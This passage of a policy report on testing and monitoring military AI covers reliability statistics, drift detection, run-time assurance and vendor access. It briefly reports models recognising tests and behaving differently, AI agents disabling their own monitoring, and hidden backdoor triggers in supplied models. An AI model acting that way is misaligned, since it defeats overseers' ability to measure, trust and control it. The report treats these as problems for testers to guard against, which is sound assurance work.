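Engineers faced a harder version of this problem in the early 1990s, when regulators wanted critical airliner systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that failure-free testing provides little evidence that a system meets such a requirement. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

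Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar conclusion for a system with a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Testers find the most frequent faults first, and the rest take longer and longer to find, so fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

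Few military AI systems will have to meet an airliner's safety standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because advanced technology that protects a crew from the enemy may also be more likely to fail. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much anyone is willing to spend. They never set a fixed limit, although others have often credited them with one.

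Systems that handle few requests are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach the one in a billion standard in about 16 months if a system handled one request a day and they could run each request in a tenth of a second. The records summariser is closer to this case than a flight computer is. But someone has to check each answer, and at the grading pace assumed earlier, checking 2,995 summaries would take two people about 1,000 hours in total.

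Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a useful number on software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. Standards therefore tend not to require a number, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Similarly, DoD's testing manual would not require a team to run the 2,995 trials even if it could afford them.

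If the evidence can't show that a system meets the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini recommend saying so. Officials can then choose not to deploy the system, or they can openly accept a lower requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk. That seems better than claiming more than the test results support, and it fits the "responsible" principle because someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

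### Starting with some confidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods let them state their confidence before the test and then update it with the results. But a starting estimate chosen for mathematical convenience may include confidence that nobody has justified.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a cautious version of the method. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent sure the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal *g*. The calculation then assumes the worst case that fits this statement. There is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly *g*, and a 10 per cent chance that it is at the limit *p* that testers want to rule out. If *c* is the starting confidence, then after *n* clean trials the confidence becomes:

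*c*(1 − *g*)^*n* / [*c*(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to testing whether self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An earlier RAND Corporation study found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this. The cautious Bayesian method requires 69 million miles if assessors are already 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if they are only 10 per cent sure.

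The same formula gives these figures for the vehicle marker, with a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence before the test that the marker meets the goal | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is better than the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Here, 95 per cent is the probability that the marker meets the standard. The earlier figure of 2,995 means only that a marker at the limit would pass one time in 20.

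A programme manager who claims a starting confidence of 90 per cent can cut the test by almost three-quarters, so it matters who chooses the figure. The developers' reputation would be a weak defence of such a claim for a neural network. Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence behind most claims for development methods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance, and suggest basing the confidence on a simple backup that doesn't use machine learning, such as a mechanism that stops the car safely. DoD could have the operational test agency choose the figure, since the agency doesn't answer to the programme.

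### Can results survive an update?

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), from the University of Warwick, criticises the usual practice of either reusing old results in full or discarding them, and shows how to reuse them in part. Its example is a self-driving car that has been driven through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city. Assessors are 80 per cent sure that the car fails less than once in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones.

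That saves some testing, but many winter scenarios add only a little confidence, and the total gain is limited. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises the assessors' confidence from about 84 to 90 per cent, and further winter driving adds very little. The method also requires that the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones, which a unit that takes its marker from desert to forest has no reason to believe.

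An update raises the same question about two versions of the software. Suppose a company has driven 69 million miles without a death and then changes its program. Zhao and colleagues find that the company needs no more driving if it is certain that the new version is no worse, about 19 million more miles if it is 99 per cent sure, and 170 million if it is 80 per cent sure. The last figure is more than the first version needed because there was already good reason to believe that the first version met the goal when its testing started, whereas the new version has only the claim that it is probably no worse than the first to support it.

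The British directive suggests that a new system should be at least equivalent overall to the one it replaces. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such rules don't specify how much weight to give a belief in equivalence. The Warwick and Zhao calculations show that this weight makes an enormous difference.

A good record of past updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good monthly updates, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the next was bad. They also warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it could make the program.

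Retraining the marker on a few hundred extra images is a small change, but the Department of War's January 2026 strategy will often involve replacing the whole model, because it aims to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of their release. The old test questions would still be worth reusing after a replacement, but few of the old results would be.

Testers also need good records to reuse old results. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records that a classifier failed but not how, even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the marker, four failures in 50,000 could be four missed tanks or four farm trucks labelled as military. The records should include the type of each error, the software version, the place and the weather.

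### Certifying the type and checking the copies

Aviation authorities approve a design once and then check that each aircraft matches it. The same approach could work well for the vehicle marker. Testers would put one type of drone through the long test campaign. For each later copy, a technician would confirm that the software file is identical, point the camera at a printed test card and try the off switch. This might take half an hour.

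The short check is necessary because hardware varies. If one drone in 20 leaves the factory with a misaligned camera, a team that tests a single drone 2,995 times will probably miss the defect. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one drone in 20 has it, testers need to inspect 59 randomly chosen drones and find no misaligned cameras, but they don't need to fly each drone thousands of times.

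Under type certification, every copy also shares the same faults, so an enemy who discovers how to hide a truck from one drone can hide it from all 200 on the same day. Testing each drone individually would not remove this weakness.

The approach works less well for language models, because it isn't clear what the type would be. Each of the 103,000 agents that DoD's staff built on GenAI.mil has its own instructions. Running 2,995 trials on each agent would require grading more than 300 million outputs.

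DoD could instead certify a class of agents, such as those that shorten unclassified text and can't open personnel files. Software would block access to those files, and testers would try to get around the block. They would also test a random sample of agents from the class. If a clerk then wrote a new prompt within those limits, the resulting agent would not need its own test. The certificate would show that a particular agent's mistakes are unlikely to reach a promotion board, but not that its summaries are accurate.

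### Simulation

Computers can run millions of simulated trials overnight. In a simulated province, the software also records each truck's position, so nobody has to label the footage. DoD's developmental testing office (DTE&A) plans to rely more on simulation, according to its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

Simulation shifts the doubt to the test itself. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast computers have made very long tests practical, so people now have to ask whether they can trust the test equipment and the program that decides which answers are right. A million trials without a failure show that the marker fails less than about three times in a million in the simulated province, but they don't show how often it fails with mud on the lens unless the simulator includes mud.

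Testers therefore need real flights to check the simulator. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) propose pooling results from simulations, cheap substitutes and real equipment into one "body of evidence". Their example, software that finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video, is very close to the vehicle marker. They compare sharp footage with blurred footage, a cheap drone with a better one, and scenes from video games with film from a real war. In one test, a map of the errors showed that most were near the edges of the picture, so testers would know where to look on the next flight.

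Testers do not yet have a formula for combining results from simulated and real flights. Someone still has to measure how much a simulated truck differs from a real one and how much that difference affects the network. Until then, it seems safest to use simulation to find faults and rule out bad versions cheaply, and to base the final estimate of the failure rate on real flights.

### Testing combinations

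Combinatorial testing, suggested earlier for the marker, means choosing flights that together include every pair of conditions. It would take 20 flights for the 120 combinations here. The method comes from ordinary software, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) adapt combinatorial testing to systems that learn from data by looking for pairs of features that occur in the test data but not in the training data. In one experiment, they trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network correctly identified 49 per cent of images whose pairs of features had all appeared in training, and 18 per cent of images with at least one new pair.

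Testers could do this for the marker without access to the network. If the training footage includes snow and forests but never a snowy forest, they should fly there first.

The choice of features matters a great deal, as *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) also stresses. Cody and colleagues found no relationship between new pairs and errors until they added a feature that changed when they rotated the image. If nobody lists dust from passing convoys as a condition, nobody will plan a flight to test it. Testing with random and unusual inputs, called fuzzing, can expose some of the conditions that people forget.

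Combinatorial tests also don't produce a failure rate. Even if the 20 flights were a random sample, 20 clean results would be compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent. Testers can't infer results between the points they have tested either, because, as DTE&A explains, no underlying theory predicts how a learned system will behave there.

### What can engineers prove?

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so it needs no sample, and it also covers every identical copy. Suppose a short program sits between the marker and the crew's screen and deletes any box based on video more than one second old. Engineers could prove that no such box reaches the screen. They could also prove that the summariser's software copies the allergy field onto the page unchanged, or that an agent can't open a file without the right permission.

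Littlewood and Strigini point out that people and software make mistakes in proofs, though better tools reduce the number. They also raise a more fundamental problem, which is that a proof is about a formal description of the product, and the description may not match the world. If the camera's clock runs two seconds fast, old video looks new, and the crew will see outdated boxes even though the proof is correct. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

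Proofs are most useful for the governable principle and for the parts of a system that restrain the AI. Salako and Muhammad describe self-driving cars with one channel that proposes a manoeuvre, a second that checks it and a third that takes over if the check fails. If the restraining part is simple enough to prove correct, the proof can justify the starting confidence that shortens a Bayesian test.

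### Enemies and systems that learn

The calculations above treat failures as accidents, but an enemy can cause them on purpose. Suppose the marker misses one truck in 1,000 because of a certain pattern of netting. If an enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every truck, the failure rate could approach 100 per cent with no change to the software. The 2,995 clean trials would still be an accurate record of how the marker performed before anyone tried to defeat it. Testers should therefore report what a hostile team achieved, and how long it took, separately from the failure rate.

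A system that keeps learning after testing also undermines the result, because the tested version no longer exists. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to measure it at each point of interest, which takes even more testing. A programme could avoid this by freezing the marker in the field and releasing what it has learned as numbered updates. But the unit would adapt more slowly, and DTE&A expects fixed configurations for testing to become "a thing of the past".

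### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that engineers in the 1990s did not have. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some of tests and some of real use, and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

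Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, which does not show whether they act differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its behaviour on safety questions.

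Even an occasional change in behaviour could distort a test badly. Suppose the summariser invents a diagnosis in 1 per cent of real files but never does so when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests in ten. Testers will measure an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and a clean run of 2,995 trials will provide only as much evidence as about 300 undetected ones. The vehicle marker doesn't have this problem because it only classifies images, although its crews may well notice that they are in a test.

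The companies that build these models are cautious about their own results. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. Li and colleagues' benchmark also measures how easily models can identify each test, so a test agency could use it to discard the most obvious ones. For the summariser, real files would probably be the hardest to recognise as tests. Doctors could check 300 old files by hand, and the agency could then mix them with unchecked files in the ordinary queue over several weeks.

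## What can monitoring after deployment show?

Once the hypothetical records summariser is in ordinary use, every file it summarises is real, so there is no test for the model to detect. Monitoring can also reveal faults that did not exist when testers finished, such as errors that begin when farmers in a province buy a new make of truck. But monitoring finds a fault only after the system has begun making mistakes, and by then someone may already have been harmed.

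DoD's operational testing manual requires a monitoring plan. The common tools for carrying one out provide evidence on different principles.

| Tool | Use on the vehicle marker | Principle it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record each box, the software version and the crew's response | Traceable and responsible |
| Drift detection | Compare recent footage or errors with those in testing | Reliable, and equitable if staff compare districts |
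| Alerts | Warn the crew or the programme office of a problem | Governable |
| Automatic disengagement | Clear the boxes when a measurement passes a limit | Governable |
| Return to an earlier version | Undo a bad update | Governable |
| Incident reports | Let people describe what went wrong | Responsible |
| Retest triggers | Send the marker back to testers after a set change | Reliable |

### How soon would anyone notice a decline?

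Suppose the marker labelled 95 per cent of vehicles correctly in testing, and its accuracy in the field has fallen to 90 per cent. Staff check a random sample of its labels against the truth. They want at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5 per cent test) and an 80 per cent chance of noticing the fall if it is real (80 per cent power). If *a* is the old accuracy and *b* the new one, the number of labelled outcomes they need is roughly:

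*n* = [(1.645√(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84√(*b*(1 − *b*))) / (*a* − *b*)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. Here the top of the fraction is about 0.61 and the bottom is 0.05, so *n* is about 150.

| Fall in accuracy | Labelled outcomes needed | Expected errors in that sample, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 8 and 15 |
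| 99% to 98% | 790 | 8 and 16 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 8,000 | 8 and 16 |
| 95% to 94% | 3,100 | 155 and 186 |

In each of the first three rows, the error rate doubles, and staff need a sample large enough to contain about eight errors at the original rate and about sixteen at the doubled rate. A very accurate system takes longer to make that many errors, so its decline is harder to notice.

The formula is approximate because errors come in whole numbers. With 150 outcomes, an alarm set at 12 errors would catch the fall 83 per cent of the time but give a false alarm 7 per cent of the time. An alarm set at 13 would catch the fall 75 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 4 per cent of the time.

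Repeated checks cause more false alarms. If staff ran the 5 per cent test every week on fresh data, they would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and the programme office might start ignoring the alarms. Allowing only one false alarm in 1,000 weekly checks would cut the yearly chance to 5 per cent, but staff would then need about 340 labelled outcomes a week.

Monitoring could also miss a problem in a small district. If 2 per cent of the sample comes from one district, 150 outcomes include about three from there, far too few to show that the marker has become worse for its residents. To monitor the equitable principle, staff would have to sample that district much more heavily.

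### Why labels are scarce in combat

These calculations assume that someone finds out which labels were right. A doctor can compare the summariser's page with the file, but with the marker, a crew may report a truck and fly on, and nobody may ever learn whose it was. Even after a strike, the wreckage may not show whose truck was hit. If patrols or other sensors confirm 50 identifications a week, staff will need three weeks to collect 150 outcomes and more than three years to collect 8,000.

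The confirmed cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. Soldiers mostly inspect vehicles they have stopped or attacked, and many of these will have had a military label. They have no reason to visit a tank that the marker missed. The results might therefore reveal false alarms but almost none of the misses.

Analysts could label footage after the flight, with more time than the crew had. Companies that build self-driving cars use trained labellers for this, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The analysts should label randomly chosen footage, including scenes where the marker drew no box, before seeing the marker's labels. But if the video is too coarse, they will also be guessing.

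Developers should be careful about using crews' decisions as labels. If a crew accepts a false box and the developers retrain the network on it, the network learns to repeat the mistake.

### Changes in the input are only an indirect sign

Monitoring software can compare new footage with the training footage without being given any correct answers. It can track haze, brightness, the size of vehicles and the network's confidence scores, and it might raise an alert within minutes. But these measurements can change when accuracy does not. For example, a new lens coating might tint every image and set off an alert even though the marker works as well as before.

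The marker's output can also become much less useful with hardly any change in the footage. In the earlier example, one vehicle in 100 was military, the marker got 95 per cent of each kind right, and 16 per cent of its military labels were correct. If most of the enemy's army leaves and only one vehicle in 1,000 is military, only 2 per cent of those labels will be correct. Yet the share of vehicles labelled military will fall only from 5.9 to 5.1 per cent. Software that looked for changes in the footage or the labels could easily miss this.

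Confidence scores are an unreliable substitute for outcomes. The Air Force's experimental missile network stayed about 90 per cent confident while it was usually wrong. With a million frames a day, even trivial differences will almost always be statistically significant, so programmes should set alert levels by how much accuracy fell in testing after a change of a given size. Input monitoring is probably most useful for deciding where to use scarce labels. If footage from one valley suddenly looks unfamiliar, analysts can check that valley first.

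### Logs and incident reports

A useful log entry for the marker would contain the image, the box and its confidence score, the time and place, the software version, and whether the crew accepted the box and how quickly. Auditors need these records to check whether the system is "traceable". The response times also give some evidence about whether its use is "responsible", since a crew that accepts every box within a second has probably not looked closely.

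An AI agent's log should be kept where the agent can't change it, because AI agents have sometimes interfered with their own monitoring, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports.

Logs can record only what their designers thought to measure, so people also need a way to report surprises. The Department of Defense requires test organisations to "document unexpected outcomes" in the operational environment, but its manual does not set out how to report incidents, including who must file a report, by when and to whom.

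Reports can reveal new kinds of fault, but they are a poor measure of how common faults are. If crews file four reports in May and twelve in June, the marker may be getting worse, or an officer may have reminded everyone to file. The farmer whose truck the marker mislabelled can't file a report unless DoD accepts them from outside the department. A soldier who never learns that software summarised her file can't report a fault in the summary either.

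### Switching off, going back and testing again

When monitoring finds a problem, the simplest response is to warn the crew. Automatic disengagement is faster, but it can remove a tool when the crew most needs it, and an enemy who learned that smoke triggers it would use smoke. The manual also mentions "safer modes". In such a mode, the marker could keep drawing boxes but stop labelling vehicles as military or civilian, which would still give the crew some help while removing the most dangerous part of the output.

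Returning to an earlier version is a good remedy for a bad update, but it helps much less with drift, because the earlier version was trained on even older footage. It may also bring back a weakness that the update fixed. A programme that relies on this remedy has to keep the earlier version on the aircraft, since a unit with a poor radio link can't download it quickly.

MITRE's *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024) warns that retesting after every model change may be "expensive, infeasible or impractical". Triggers let a programme match the test to the change. These triggers for the marker are invented.

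| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Any retraining | Rerun the stored test footage |
| A new camera | Stored footage from that camera, then test flights |
| A move to a new region | Label a local sample before crews rely on the marker |
| Error rate above 8 per cent in the weekly sample | Suspend military labels and find the cause |

Rerunning old tests after a change is called regression testing. Suppose the old and new versions of the marker both process 2,000 stored images. Both are right on 1,850 and both are wrong on 60. Only the new version is right on another 60, and only the old version is right on the remaining 30. Accuracy rises from 94 to 95.5 per cent, but the new version fails on 30 images that the old one got right. If 25 of those come from one district, the update has raised the average but made the marker less accurate in that district, so testers should look at the 30 images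 as well as overall accuracy.

The National Academies committee agreed with DOT&E that every "substantive" update to a system that can lead to lethal effects needs an operational test before fielding. The test could be short and run in simulation, and the committee expected later versions usually to need less testing than early ones. This is a sensible compromise, but programme managers in a hurry have an incentive to call an update minor, which is harder to do when there are written criteria for which changes require a test.

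### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance addresses dangers that develop too quickly for outcome data, which takes weeks to collect, to help, such as an aircraft seconds from hitting the ground. Engineers pair a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple monitor that they can verify. The monitor lets the controller's commands through unless one would break a safety limit. It then switches control to a simple backup, such as one that climbs to level flight.

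The approach avoids a problem with certification. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) reports that neural networks that control aircraft are difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria. One reason is that engineers can't trace anything in a learned component's code to a design requirement, according to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). A monitor should keep the aircraft safe even if the network behaves unexpectedly.

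Fighter jets already have such a system for human pilots. When a jet is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes over and pulls it up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a less abrupt method on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had earlier flown dogfights under AI control. The system, Guardrails, gradually mixes the pilot's commands with the backup's.

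1. Engineers write each limit as a function *h* that is zero or more when the aircraft is safe. For an altitude floor of 2,000 metres, *h* could be the altitude minus 2,000.
2. In flight, the computer predicts what would happen over the next *T* seconds if the backup manoeuvre began now.
3. It calculates a safety margin, which is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest value of *h* during those *T* seconds, and a second function, *h*<sub>b</sub>, at the end of them. If *h*<sub>b</sub> is zero or more, the aircraft has reached a condition in which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.
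4. It sets a number *λ* between 0 and 1 according to how close the aircraft is to the edge of safety. At 0 the pilot has full control, and at 1 the backup does.

For example, a jet diving at 3,000 metres might level out at 2,300 if the backup took over immediately. Its margin is then at most 300 metres. The backup gets more of the control as the margin shrinks.

The team flew 14 scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, with limits on g-forces, altitude and area, separately and in combination. The pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails enforced all of them. Fourteen successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 19 per cent, so most of the assurance comes from the mathematical proof, which depends on how well the team's model describes the real aircraft.

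Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights. Singletary and colleagues designed the system to supervise AI as well, but an AI controller might issue commands that no pilot would try. When AI flew the X-62A, an older system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes further tests of safety rules for autonomous vehicles. Engineers also use human backup as well as a monitor. In the test plan in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a neural network flies as wingman to a crewed aircraft, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

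### Which ethical requirements can be rules?

A monitor can check an ethical requirement only by calculating some quantity in real time from reliable information. This is possible for some requirements, but not for many of the most important ones.

| Requirement for an armed drone | Could a simple monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Do not fire into a marked area around a hospital | Yes, if the coordinates are correct |
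| Do not select new targets after losing the radio link | Yes |
| Do not attack farm trucks | No. The monitor would have to recognise a farm truck, which is the problem the network is there to solve |
| Do not make more errors in one district than in another | No. This depends on many labels and on outcomes that arrive late or never |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | No. Someone must weigh the harm against the military advantage |
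| Use appropriate judgment and care | No. This describes people |

Engineers can replace some of these with a cruder rule. For example, a drone could hold fire whenever its sensors detect more than a set number of people within 50 metres of the target. The monitor can enforce the number, but whoever chose it made the ethical decision, perhaps months earlier and without knowing who those people would be. The rule also fails if the sensors miss people indoors.

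Rules can also conflict. A drone might have to leave its permitted area to avoid hitting a hillside. NASA has worked on an architecture with several monitors and a "Moral Compass", which includes rules for when safety should take priority. Testers can check whether a drone follows such rules, but people have to decide whether the priorities are right.

The same limit applies to the records summariser. Simple software can make sure that the summary includes allergies, but it can't check that the summary gives a fair picture of the soldier.

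### What the National Academies found in 2023

The Air Force was poorly prepared for most of this when the National Academies committee studied it. The committee found no standard process for testing and sustaining AI, and described the existing work as largely "ad hoc and bespoke". DOT&E had published no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI. Nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the Air Force and Space Force.

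Project Maven was a partial exception. One developer built a test system for it that cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. But the tools the committee saw mainly measured a vision model's accuracy in isolation and did not fully test how it worked inside a larger system.

The committee wanted fielded systems to have instruments that record changes in their performance, to be monitored while running, and to be regression-tested after retraining. It also wanted a faster route for urgent fixes. Units could already request emergency reprogramming of electronic warfare equipment, and the committee suggested learning from that process when writing one for AI.

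DoD's 2024 manual and 2025 guidebook have since filled much of the gap in guidance, except for generative AI. But monitoring also requires recorders on aircraft and people to label the data, and DOT&E has lost most of its civilian posts since it wrote the manual.

### Weak links, secret logs and crews' privacy

Commercial monitoring tools usually assume a constant, fast connection. The National Academies committee warned that most Air Force operations lack one, especially in a crisis. Ten hours of flight video at 5 megabits a second comes to 22.5 gigabytes, which would take more than ten days to send over a 200-kilobit-a-second link. Fifty small images of boxes would take less than two minutes over the same link.

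The aircraft therefore has to choose what to send. Some self-driving cars save data when the software and the driver disagree, and the marker could save a clip whenever a crew rejected or added a box. This would miss errors that both the marker and the crew made, so the aircraft should also save a random sample. The committee also expected some units to retrain and retest models in the field. These units could adapt faster, but each might soon have a different version, and auditors could trace a box only if every unit eventually sent back its version and records.

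Secrecy can make a log less useful by keeping it apart from the record of the outcome. The developer may hold the marker's logs, while the report identifying the truck is on a network that the developer can't access. A cleared team could match the two and pass on only the type of error. But if the team removed the location for security, nobody outside it could check whether the errors mostly affected one district. The committee recommended protected storage for data at every level of classification, which would help authorised staff but not the public.

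Logs also record the people who use the system. A record of how many seconds each operator spent on each box is good evidence of judgment, but a commander could also use it to rank operators or punish slow ones. Crews who expect this may click through boxes faster or stop reporting their own mistakes, which would make the data less useful. Another risk is that the summariser's logs may contain medical details of the soldiers in the files.

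DoD could give records that identify individuals only to a small safety team and show commanders totals for each unit. It would need an exception for suspected misconduct, because under the responsible principle someone must be accountable for a bad strike. Crews should know before they fly what would trigger the exception.

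## What can be verified when a company supplies the model?

When DoD uses a company's language model, each side has evidence that the other lacks. The company knows what it trained the model on and which of its own tests the model failed. DoD knows what its staff ask the model to do and what happens next. Much of that is classified, so the company may not learn what happened after its model made a mistake.

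Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued DoD in March 2026 over its exclusion from defence work, and the case has produced an unusually detailed account of this split. The undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe Claude Gov, a version that DoD has used since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After Anthropic hands over the model, it can't see DoD's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. DoD and the cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it, by sending it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

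How much such tests can establish depends on what the testers may examine.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often does the summariser omit an allergy from these files? | Did the model see these files in training? |
| Training data | Did it see them? | What did it learn from them? |
| Weights (the model's internal numbers) | Is this the version we tested? Which small changes to an input make it fail? | What did the company's own tests find? |
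| The supplier's staff | What did those tests find? | Have the staff left anything out? |

### Queries only

A tester with query access can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to run most of the tests of the imaginary records summariser, including the paired files for men and women and the count of invented facts, and to find out which requests a model refuses.

A test score may be too high if test files have leaked into the supplier's training data. Suppose 30 per cent of the files leaked, and the model summarises 99 per cent of those correctly but only 85 per cent of new files. Testers would measure 89 per cent, and they couldn't tell from the answers that the leak had raised the score. Public benchmarks are a bigger risk than real personnel files, which are unlikely to be in the training data unless DoD sent them to the company's servers during an earlier test.

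Queries are also a poor way to find a deliberately hidden fault. Suppose the summariser drops allergies only from files that contain one particular clinic code out of 10,000 equally common ones. A test on 2,995 random files has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one such file, and testers who saw a single omission would probably treat it as a random error. If the trigger were a string of random words that no real file contains, ordinary testing would never find it.

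If the model runs on the supplier's computers, testers can't be sure which version they are querying, because the supplier could replace the model at any time without changing its name.

### Weights and training data

Testers who have the model's weights can check in seconds whether they match the version they tested. They compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the tested version's hash.

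Access to the weights also makes it easier to search for failures. A tester who can only query the vehicle marker has to try one picture after another. With the weights, the tester can calculate which small changes to a picture of a farm truck would most raise its "military" score, make those changes and repeat. In minutes, this can find a paint pattern that random trials would miss. With a language model, testers can use the weights to look for internal signals that the model has recognised a test.

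The weights are still billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules. A tester may find no hidden trigger because there is none or because the tester searched for the wrong thing.

Testers with access to the training data can search it for copies of their test files and for gaps, such as a lack of footage of snowy forests. Records of who labelled the data, and how, provide evidence for the "traceable" and "equitable" principles that testers could not get by querying the model. Suppliers have commercial reasons to withhold all this material, because a competitor could use it to build a rival product.

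### The supplier's staff

A supplier's engineers know which datasets they discarded and which faults they failed to fix. If the summariser starts inventing diagnoses, the engineers may recognise the cause in an hour, while a test team would need weeks to find it.

The company's engineers also have an interest in the result. An engineer who sits beside a personnel officer may suggest a better prompt, and the test would measure the officer and the engineer together. Federal law already limits what a manufacturer's employees can do in operational tests of major programmes. A reasonable arrangement is to have the engineers in the room for developmental testing and send them written questions during operational testing. They would need security clearances to see most of the failures that matter, since the prompt that caused a failure may be secret.

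### What GAO found in 13 purchases

DoD gets any of this access only if the contract provides for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, covers 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were DoD's. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble with data rights, which determine who may use, copy and share the data and software. They also had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract.

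| DoD case | What the AI does | What officials told GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Finds possible targets in imagery for people to assess | Early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account |
| Cyclops | Helps the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle with targeting | One vendor wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year, and the Army refused |
| Project Linchpin | Provides shared AI infrastructure for the Army, including testing services | Buyers often overlook the cost of running AI after training it |
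| NIPRGPT | Provides a chatbot for staff across DoD | The Air Force bought development support as a service |

Maven shows how leaving a requirement out of a contract can prevent testing later. To get the technology quickly, DoD first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, and still wanted more training afterwards. Their practice of giving several vendors small contracts and testing the products before committing to a large purchase looks worth copying.

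Contract terms limited what the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian agency, could do with two tools. It bought a planning tool quickly through an existing contract, but the terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Another tool assessed storm damage from the air, but the agency had not obtained the rights to share the results with state governments. A DoD office with similar terms might be unable to retest its summariser after an update, or to warn another office about what it found.

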